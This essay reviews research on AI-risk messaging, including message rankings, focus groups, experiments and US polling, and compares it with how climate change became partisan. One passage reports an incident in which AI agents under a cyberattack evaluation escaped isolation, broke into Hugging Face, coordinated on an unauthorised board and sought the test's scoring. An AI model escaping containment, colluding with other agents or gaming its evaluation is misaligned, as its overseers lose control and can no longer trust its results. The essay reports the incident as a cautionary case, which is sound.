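Researchers have studied warnings about AI much less than warnings about climate change, and have run nothing on the scale of the climate megastudies. The work so far consists of a ranking exercise, some focus groups, a handful of experiments and many polls. Their results often seem to contradict each other, mostly because the questions differed.

### Ranking messages against each other

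The advice to lead with jobs and children relies heavily on one test by the Seismic Foundation. In October 2025, its researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

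The method was maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give nearly everything four out of five.

Suppose ten people each see the same four messages once and choose like this. (The numbers are invented.)

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
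|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | -2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | -4 |

The jobs message easily scored highest. The test shows which message people prefer, but it can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind, because nobody answered the questions without reading the messages. Everyone had to pick a best and a worst, so ten people who found all four messages dull and wouldn't sign anything could produce the same table as ten people who would sign a petition after reading any of them. Because the scores always add up to zero, a message can come last even if it works.

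In the real test, jobs came first, children second and weapons in the middle. The three messages about children did about equally well. People more often picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The abstract of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* says existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

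Three sentences is also a small sample for judging a theme. One message that scored very badly, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, pulled the mental health theme's average down from about zero.

Warnings about weapons of mass destruction, a future harm, did better than warnings about inequality and mental health, problems many people already have. The result therefore doesn't show that present harms work better than future ones, as campaigners often conclude. Concern about jobs, the winning theme, also didn't lead straight to politics. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but mostly thought it was up to them to retrain.

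Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, came closer to measuring action in a randomised trial in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored how willing each text made them to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other scores to it, so 14 probably doesn't mean that 14 readers in 100 would act. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

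Extinction came last in both countries, which is fairly good evidence that it's a weak opening line when used alone. It's less certain which theme is strongest, because Seismic's six themes didn't include environmental damage.

### Why extinction might put people off

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction did poorly. All three come from older research on other subjects, and the paper acknowledges that it has no direct experiments on AI.

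One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, but this is probably not the main obstacle, because other messages about death don't fail. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people cling to their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then catch their attention and get dismissed. Yet people in Seismic's focus groups who talked about children kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots. Warnings about cancer also mention death, and the large 2015 analysis of health campaigns found that frightening messages generally worked.

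The Seismic paper itself raises a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. It answers that many viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That may well be right, but it would mean that familiarity helped the film and that the number of deaths in it didn't weaken its effect.

Some of the disbelief probably also comes from people underestimating anything that grows by doubling. If AI helps to build better AI, progress could speed up sharply, and someone who expects steady progress will find a disaster within a few years absurd. But most people who fear for their jobs also expect AI to get a lot better, and they came to expect this without understanding exponential growth.

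The third reason is that people respond best to information about themselves, and nobody has personal experience of losing control to a machine. Search data give this some support. People in the US and elsewhere hardly ever searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when Raine's death was in the news. The 2023 extinction statement had made little difference to searches.

Other evidence, however, suggests that people can worry about things they don't expect to happen to them, although they may still not do anything about it. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society, and reported the results in *Study Report* on the website Clearer Thinking. About 55 percent were highly concerned for society and 35 percent for themselves. Only 2.4 percent worried more about themselves than about society.

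*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested the idea directly, though not on AI risk. In two experiments, people worked with an AI to imagine a distant policy problem as an episode in their own lives, and both problems came to feel closer. Support for action on cyberattacks against satellites then rose by 0.67 standard deviations compared with a placebo, a large effect. Support for action on cuts to science funding rose by only 0.10, which could have been chance. The experimenters suggest that making a risk feel close changes attitudes most when people haven't made up their minds. People's views are probably less settled on superintelligence than on taxes, but nobody has tried the exercise on superintelligence.

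The essay on extinction risk adds that a story in which everybody dies has nobody to rescue. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has some evidence for this. The post compared several stories about harm from AI, and the most compelling one was about a single identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was invented, while the rest came from news reports. So a catastrophe that hasn't happened can hold people's attention if they can picture one person in it.

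### What persuaded conservatives

In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, showing researchers which sentences win them over or lose them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in late July and mid-August 2026, with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

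The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The researchers then rewrote the script, and as they did, the details of a real incident came out.

Earlier in July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had tried to isolate the agents, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had been talking to each other on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning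 shot", and Sanders and Casar cited it when they announced their bill to ban superintelligence.

In August the researchers replaced the script's quotes from company heads with this story. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Scenarios that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. The researchers had expected to win trust with familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, before raising the larger danger, but they hadn't expected to need a real example in between.

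These were small focus groups, which a few confident talkers can sway, so the results don't show what share of conservatives would change their minds. The researchers also changed other things between rounds. They replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had fallen flat, with one that AI is dehumanising. They also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The incident was probably the biggest change, but nobody heard the new script without it, so its effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

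The company heads' failure to persuade matters for campaigners because many still open with the 2023 extinction statement, which gets much of its force from the executives who signed it. When Anthropic (2026) asked Americans whom they trusted to make decisions about AI, 43 percent named independent experts. Only 15 percent named AI companies, fewer than named the federal government. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton might therefore persuade people whom Altman doesn't, although trusting someone to decide isn't the same as believing their warnings.

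Engagious also found in July that people supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" and more local control over data centers. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted these measures. Some liberals liked the rules but doubted anyone would enforce them.

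A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, is consistent with these findings. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most policies with the strongest objection to them, asked voters several questions in more than one framing, and found that support for oversight held up. Voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban.

If so, a campaign for testing and reporting rules needs people to care enough to write to their representative, but it doesn't need to convince them that AI could kill everybody. A campaign for a worldwide halt still has to argue that AI could cause extinction.

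The focus groups also heard an optimistic script, the kind an AI company might use. It promised longer lives, more food, a stronger economy and an endlessly patient tutor for every child, and people mostly didn't believe it. Yet 48 percent of Americans in Anthropic's survey put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. People can want a cure and still distrust a company that promises one, so safety campaigners who open with the same list of benefits may also be disbelieved.

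### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many researchers who work on bias and misinformation object to extinction warnings because they expect them to distract from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

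The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These shifts are modest, but they came from five headlines. Extinction warnings can therefore change beliefs about extinction, an effect that a ranking like Seismic's cannot detect.

Reading about AI catastrophe didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. This is the study's best evidence that catastrophe warnings distract from present harms. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, too small to distinguish from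 zero. In the first experiment, catastrophe headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capacity for present harm.

In every condition, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, but they rated the impact about equally if each were to happen. Most people, then, seem to think a catastrophe would matter but doubt that it will happen. This fits the reaction to Hugging Face, which made the danger easier to believe without making it worse.

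Hoes and Gilardi have shown that extinction warnings don't make members of the public care less about bias or lost jobs. But a rating scale lets someone be very worried about everything at once, while a minister with time for one AI bill in a session, or a newspaper with one free page, has to choose between issues. Critics who worry about what legislators and editors do with their time could still be right, and testing that would mean counting bills and column inches.

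### A reading packet and a lecture

Longer warnings seem to do more than headlines. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views before and after reading several pages of text. They mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affected readers' views, and found that it made very little difference. To check that reading could change people's minds in one sitting, they gave another group a packet they called "Doomsday", with extracts from three articles about catastrophic risk.

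The 97 people in that group came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. For the effect on society, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if the packet had changed views than if it hadn't. That ratio measures the strength of the evidence that views changed, not the size of the change. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to the packet's subject. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after, which may have made a real change hard to detect.

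The fall in confidence about testing should concern campaigners, because many of them are asking for independent testing. Readers who learn that AI is dangerous and conclude that testers can't catch the danger may decide that only a ban will work, or they may give up, as Witte's model predicts for people who have no faith in the remedy. The researchers didn't ask about bans or willingness to act, so either response is possible.

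The test of this packet had no control group, and people who read 7 or 8 pages of warnings and then see similar questions can guess what the researchers expect. The same is true of a pilot by Noah Wilson, in which people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more in favour of federal regulation, but people tend to say yes when asked whether a text has just changed their minds.

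In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

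The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

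The people in the hall had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title, and even before it began their median estimate was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The speaker was also one of the researchers who surveyed the audience. The result therefore supports Soares's view that a blunt speaker can win over an audience, but only one that chose to come. It doesn't show how someone who finds the title ridiculous would react, and the audience survey didn't ask whether anyone planned to act.

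### What Americans say they fear

Polls show what people already think, whereas message tests show how they respond to a warning. Anthropic commissioned one of the largest polls on AI, a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and published it in June 2026. Respondents rated how much each of 20 possible harms worried them.

Job loss was the most common worry overall and in every state, with 64 percent of Americans at least somewhat worried about it. People becoming unable to think for themselves was second, at 56 percent, and misinformation was third, at 52 percent. Americans were more worried about criminals, governments and terrorists using AI than about AI "going rogue". Still, at least a quarter worried about each harm on the list, so tens of millions of people already have some worry about rogue AI.

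Anthropic sells AI, which is a reason to treat the results with caution, but several of them don't favor the company. When asked what would best make AI benefit humanity, 47 percent of respondents chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44 percent chose putting safety before growth, and 27 percent chose slowing development.

A few weeks earlier, Travis M. got a different ranking from a list of 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, followed by job losses. The list left out data centers and children's access to harmful content. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least a little worried, while this study averaged how worried people were, so a very common but mild fear ranks higher under Anthropic's method. Job loss may be that kind of fear, which would fit the British trial, where texts about job losses moved people much less than texts about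 the environment did.

### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

In October 2025, extinction came last in Seismic's ranking. By August 2026, focus groups of both ideologies were taking catastrophe seriously. The difference could be due to the different methods, the Hugging Face incident or a change in public opinion.

Much of the difference in results comes from the methods. Seismic's participants compared single messages, while the focus groups heard a whole argument that began with jobs and children and ended with things the government could do. A sentence about extinction can do worse than one about jobs in a direct comparison and still work well ten minutes into an argument. When British participants read about extinction by itself in March 2026, that message again ranked last.

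The incident seems to explain why the July script failed with conservatives and the August one worked, since the same firm tested both with the same method two or three weeks apart. Most people in the August groups hadn't heard of Hugging Face, so they learned about the incident from the script, not from news coverage. Campaigners in 2025 could have told stories of this kind too, but they had none as dramatic.

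A change in public attitudes can't explain such a sudden shift, but it may have made people more willing to listen over the year. The polls on this are mixed. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it was 52 percent again in June 2026. But the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026), which ran that survey, says attitudes had been improving for two years before that. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, also found views of AI worsening while use rose.

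Anger has risen more clearly than worry. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act. People get angry at someone in particular, and the Hugging Face case gave them a company to blame, which a forecast about superintelligence usually doesn't. This explanation is a guess, but it would be inexpensive to test.

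Some of the contradictions come from careless reporting. The essay on extinction risk says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on the same Seismic survey, says concern has held steady at around 60 percent. The two figures probably come from differently worded questions, and people can cite whichever one supports their view of whether extinction warnings have failed.

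### What a megastudy of AI messages would need

The climate megastudies are a good model, with some changes. An AI megastudy needs a control group, which they had and Seismic's test didn't.

A test of AI warnings should also measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that in other fields a message's effect on attitudes often doesn't match its effect on behaviour, and it measured donations and effort on a fundraising task as well as opinions. A study of AI warnings could count signed petitions or letters to representatives. Support for safety rules is already so high that most messages have little room to raise it, so measuring support alone isn't enough.

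The number of participants a test needs depends on the size of the effect campaigners want to detect. If a quarter of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, researchers need about 1,250 people per message to reliably detect a rise of five percentage points, and about 7,500 to detect a rise of two. A test of ten messages and a control group would therefore need roughly 14,000 participants to detect the larger rise, or 83,000 to detect the smaller. In its proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab first planned to recruit about 1,600 people across eight conditions, or at most 200 each. A study that size would reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more, and hardly any climate message has had an effect that large.

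The most useful test would compare a warning that offers a remedy with the same warning without one, which neither climate megastudy did. Two more groups could hear the warning, one from a company head and the other from a scientist, and the researchers should then ask how much people trust the speaker. To find out whether the event has to be real, another group could read about the Hugging Face incident and another about an invented one clearly labelled as fiction.

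Participants should also hear a reply from the industry, and the researchers should question all of them again a few weeks later, rather than only a quarter, as the American climate study did.

The answers from such a study would probably go out of date. The British trial took place around the time of the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, and anger about child safety surged in people's written answers that week. The Seismic test ran just before Netflix released a film about a nuclear attack, and its researchers mentioned the film when they discussed the score for weapons. Running a smaller version every few months would be better, with the same core messages each time and a few places left open for messages about recent events.

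## How climate became a party issue, and whether AI is following

A campaigner who uses the best message from a megastudy can still lose if a politician tells half the country that the problem is made up. In the United States, both parties accepted climate change as an issue before one of them turned against it. AI campaigners want to know whether the same thing has started to happen to their issue.

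### How the climate gap opened

In the 1988 presidential campaign the Republican candidate, George H. W. Bush, said that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting "the White House effect". Two years later he signed a clean air law that used tradable permits to cut acid rain, and large majorities of both parties voted for it. In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about 76 percent of Democrats and 42 percent of Republicans said so, and by 2021 the figures were 82 and 29 percent.

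Pew Research Center asks instead whether climate change is a major threat to the country. Between 2013 and 2022, the share of Democrats who said yes rose from 58 to 78 percent, while the share of Republicans barely changed, from 22 to 23 percent. Republicans' big shift had come earlier, when the share who told Pew there was solid evidence of warming fell from about 60 percent in 2007 to 35 percent in October 2009. An explanation has to account for both the fairly sudden Republican shift around 2008 and the longer, steady rise in Democratic concern.

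### Why the parties separated

One explanation is that voters took their views on warming from party cues. Michael Tesler tested this in "Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)" (2018) by comparing warming with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives disagree with scientists. Tesler traced doubts about evolution largely to religion. Doubts about warming were strongest among the conservatives who followed politics most closely and so heard the most party cues.

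Pew found a similar pattern in 2008. Only 19 percent of Republicans with a college degree thought humans were warming the planet, compared with 31 percent of Republicans without one. Among Democrats, 75 percent of graduates thought so, compared with 52 percent of the rest. If Republicans had doubted human-caused warming because they hadn't been taught about it, the graduates should have doubted it less.

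In "Party Cues in the News" (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American climate coverage. They found that Democratic politicians appeared often and consistently called for action, while Republicans appeared less and gave more mixed signals. Republican doubt tended to rise after Democrats became more prominent in the news, which suggests that many Republicans were reacting against the other party rather than following their own. Jon Krosnick and colleagues saw this happen in 1997, when they polled Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for the Kyoto Protocol. Average opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it.

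The news studies can show only the order of events, not what caused them. Democrats talk most about climate when they have a bill to pass, which is also when opponents spend the most to stop it.

That spending is the basis of a rival explanation. The sociologist Robert Brulle's "Institutionalizing Delay" (2014) found 91 American organisations that opposed climate action and had a combined income of about $900 million a year. Many also worked on taxes or health care, so only part of that money went to climate work, though people often quote the whole sum. Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap traced how conservative think tanks attacked climate science before Kyoto and how sceptical scientists became much more prominent in congressional hearings after Republicans won Congress in 1994. Peter Jacques, Dunlap and Mark Freeman found that more than nine in ten of 141 books sceptical of environmental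 problems had links to conservative think tanks.

This shows that the effort was large and deliberate, but not that it reached voters. Merkley and Stecula found that the organised sceptics got little mainstream news coverage compared with politicians. The industry's money may have worked through the politicians instead. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group founded by the Koch brothers, asked Republican candidates to sign a pledge against climate taxes, and those who refused had to worry about the next primary. This fits Brulle's own later work with two colleagues, which compared 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and concluded that what party leaders said and did affected public concern much more than the weather or new scientific findings did.

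Comparisons between countries also support the industry explanation. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues surveyed 25 countries and found that conservative views were linked to climate doubts much more strongly in the United States than elsewhere, and that in most countries the link was weak or missing. Conservatism therefore doesn't produce disbelief by itself, and something in American politics had to connect the two.

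Al Gore, whom many people blame for the partisan split over climate, was probably the best-known of many signals to voters that it was a Democratic issue. He went to Kyoto as Clinton's vice president, lost the disputed 2000 election, and released *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006, so many Republicans learned about the subject from a man they had voted against. But the parties had begun to separate on climate in 1997, and most Republicans still saw solid evidence of warming in early 2007, after many people had seen the film.

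A different messenger might have done better. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in 2018 that corrections of false climate claims were most persuasive when they came from Republicans. Gore's campaign group seems to have understood the value of a Republican messenger. In 2008 it ran a television advertisement in which the Republican Newt Gingrich sat on a sofa with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Three years later, while running for president, Gingrich called appearing in it one of the dumbest things he had done.

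The last explanation is that Republicans decided the problem wasn't real because they disliked the remedies. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this "solution aversion" in 2014. They showed people the same scientific forecast of rising temperatures with different policies attached. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast when the policy was a tax or regulation, compared with 55 percent when it was a free-market one. Democrats' answers didn't depend on the policy. The experiment had only about 120 participants, so the true difference could be much smaller.

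Solution aversion explains why Republicans were a receptive audience, but not the timing. George H. W. Bush had signed tradable permits, a market remedy, into law for acid rain, and John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, supported them for carbon dioxide. A year later, when a Democratic president proposed much the same policy, the party's leaders turned against it and Republicans in Congress opposed it almost unanimously.

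Party cues are the best-supported direct cause of climate becoming a party issue. Industry money is a plausible reason why Republican leaders changed their cues, and the cost of the remedies made it easy to persuade people of the new position.

### Whether doom framing did it

No study shows that doom framing caused the partisan gap. Americans heard frightening warnings during the hot, dry summer of 1988, and the parties didn't divide over climate. During the years of "The Uninhabitable Earth" and Greta Thunberg's school strikes, the share of Republicans who saw climate change as a major threat stayed flat. That is weak evidence against the claim that alarm drives conservatives away, though only about a fifth of Republicans were worried to begin with, so the share had little room to fall.

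There is some evidence on the other side. In 2012 Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet had people read a news story about farm workers who might fall ill as the climate changed, and Republicans who read about victims far from home became less willing to support climate policy. The 63-country megastudy found a similar loss of policy support among people who already doubted climate change. Both studies measured the effect of one text on one day, so we can't tell from them how much the tone of the warnings contributed to a gap that took twenty years to open.

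Alarm may also have widened the gap between the parties without putting off any Republicans, if frightening articles persuaded Democrats and left Republicans unmoved. Pew's figures after 2013 fit that pattern. A campaigner would still have to decide whether gaining 20 points in one party was worth the wider gap.

### Two ways to reach 53 percent

Suppose two countries each have two parties of equal size. In the first, 54 percent of one party's voters and 52 percent of the other's support a bill. In the second, the figures are 80 percent and 26 percent. National support is 53 percent in both countries, so that number alone would not show the partisan divide in the second.

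In this example, each country has a legislature of 100 members, 50 from each party, and every member votes the way most of their own party's voters want.

| | Party one | Party two | Average | Votes for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed country | 54% | 52% | 53% | 100 |
| Divided country | 80% | 26% | 53% | 50 |

In the United States Senate, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so the divided country's bill fails.

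Real legislators aren't this mechanical, and a 52 percent majority leaves them free to vote either way. A member in the agreed country can vote yes without angering most of the party's primary voters, so the bill's sponsors can seek votes from both parties and trade favours to get them. In the divided country, three quarters of the second party's primary voters oppose the bill, so the next primary opponent will use a yes vote against any member of that party who casts one.

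Even when the country is divided over climate, the party that favors action can pass a bill if it controls both Congress and the presidency. Democrats did this in 2022 with the Inflation Reduction Act, which passed the Senate 51 to 50 with no Republican votes, under a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster. When Republicans took power, few of them had supporters who would punish them for cutting it.

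When 54 percent of one party and 52 percent of the other support a bill, it often means that few people have thought much about the subject. If a party leader then comes out strongly against the bill, the parties may divide within a few years.

### What the polls on AI show

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the reverse of the party split on climate. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats said so. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent, according to Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republican concern had been falling for two years and Democratic concern rising for four, so the parties may have been level only because the two trends were crossing. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence that AI isn't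 partisan, though people often quote them as proof.

Part of the change depends on which party runs the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI well fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. A Democrat who lost that confidence when Trump took office may have the same opinion of AI as before.

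In March, voters still seemed to see AI as neither party's issue. In an NBC News survey reported in *Poll* (Smith, 2026), 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and a plurality didn't think either party was handling it well. The same month, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether loose regulation or losing the lead to China was the greater danger, and 48 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats chose loose regulation.

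The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also ran a survey that spring. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation. Both are majorities, but the 24-point gap contradicts the article's claim that Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted it in "roughly equal measure". Better evidence that neither party had yet claimed AI as its issue came from a question about whether Kamala Harris would have handled an issue better than Trump. On AI, 24 percent thought the two would have done about the same, compared with 7 percent on immigration.

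By May a partisan gap had opened over AI companies. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from one point in 2024. In Pew's figures, the parties were one point apart in 2024 on whether AI companies would act responsibly and 12 points apart in 2026, with Democrats more distrustful. Anthropic's gap was only one point, even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. People don't seem to judge the industry as a block, at least when one company is in a dispute with the president.

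A May poll by Fox News (2026) suggests that international coordination could divide people by party. In it, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public first among priorities for regulation. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred that it act alone. This split is a problem for any plan that depends on a treaty, and it resembles the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay found over climate.

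In July, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that nearly equal shares of the two parties, 84 and 85 percent, thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for tracking change, because it repeated its spring questions that summer and 93 percent of the original respondents answered again. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats. Republicans moved at least as fast as Democrats, even though a Republican president's stated policy favored the opposite view. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also rose a little, from 53 to 58 percent.

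Several polls came out in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. When The New York Times and Siena College asked about building data centers to power AI in general, rather than locally, 47 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats were opposed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico survey in which 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China.

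Later that month, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control a priority. The parties disagreed more about competition with other countries and the environment. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

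The latest of these surveys, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 21 October and found that 74 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation. If the issue were fully divided along party lines, independents would normally fall between the two parties rather than below both.

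The table sorts the results by question, because the gap depends so much on what pollsters ask.

| Question | Pollster, date | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13, Republicans higher |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 |
| AI at least somewhat risky for society | Wisconsin, July 2026 | 84% | 85% | 1 |
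| AI developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator, October 2026 | 34% | 46% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Pew, February 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 |
| Against data centers in own area | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 54% | 69% | 15 |
| Against data centers to power AI | Times/Siena, September 2026 | 47% | 75% | 28 |
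| Government has done too little to regulate | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 58% | 80% | 22 |
| Want more regulation | Navigator, October 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 |

More regulation has majority support in both parties. A national ban on data centers has the support of 75 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans. Those figures average 61 percent, but only one party has a majority for the ban. Republicans seem more willing to keep a data center out of their own county than to stop construction nationwide.

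The polls in the table asked different questions, so the apparent jump in the gap from 1 point in July to 22 in September doesn't establish a trend. The Wisconsin question counted anyone who saw some risk, while the AP-NORC question asked about speed. Mild worry is nearly universal, so it can't divide the parties the way strong worry can. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

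### From "doomers" to a "hoax"

In 2003 James Inhofe, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, suggested that global warming might be the greatest hoax ever played on the American people. His claim had very little effect on Republican opinion until the rest of the party joined in. Four years later, about 60 percent of Republicans still told Pew that the evidence for warming was solid.

Trump's officials have begun using "doomer" as a label in the debate over AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That November David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk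 to a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good.

Billionaires do fund warnings about AI, but their money can't explain the public's distrust of it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This fits the message tests, in which extinction came last. Sacks's claim still worked as a party cue because it presented people who warned about AI to Republicans as part of a hostile network with its own donors.

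The administration's own cue then became less clear. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved alarmingly good at finding ways to break into computer systems, officials considered having the government review powerful models before their release. Trump had revoked a similar Biden requirement. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes this shift. It also describes how White House officials had been pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken AI safety bills, which suggests that those legislators did not already agree with the White House.

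On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Five days later he made the charge partisan, listing the campaign against AI among hoaxes by the "Radical Left", next to Russia and his two impeachments. He said the campaign had begun with an attack on data centers. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, contrasted this with the finding that 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the data center companies had dug their own grave. In July 2025, 99 senators had voted to keep states free to regulate AI.

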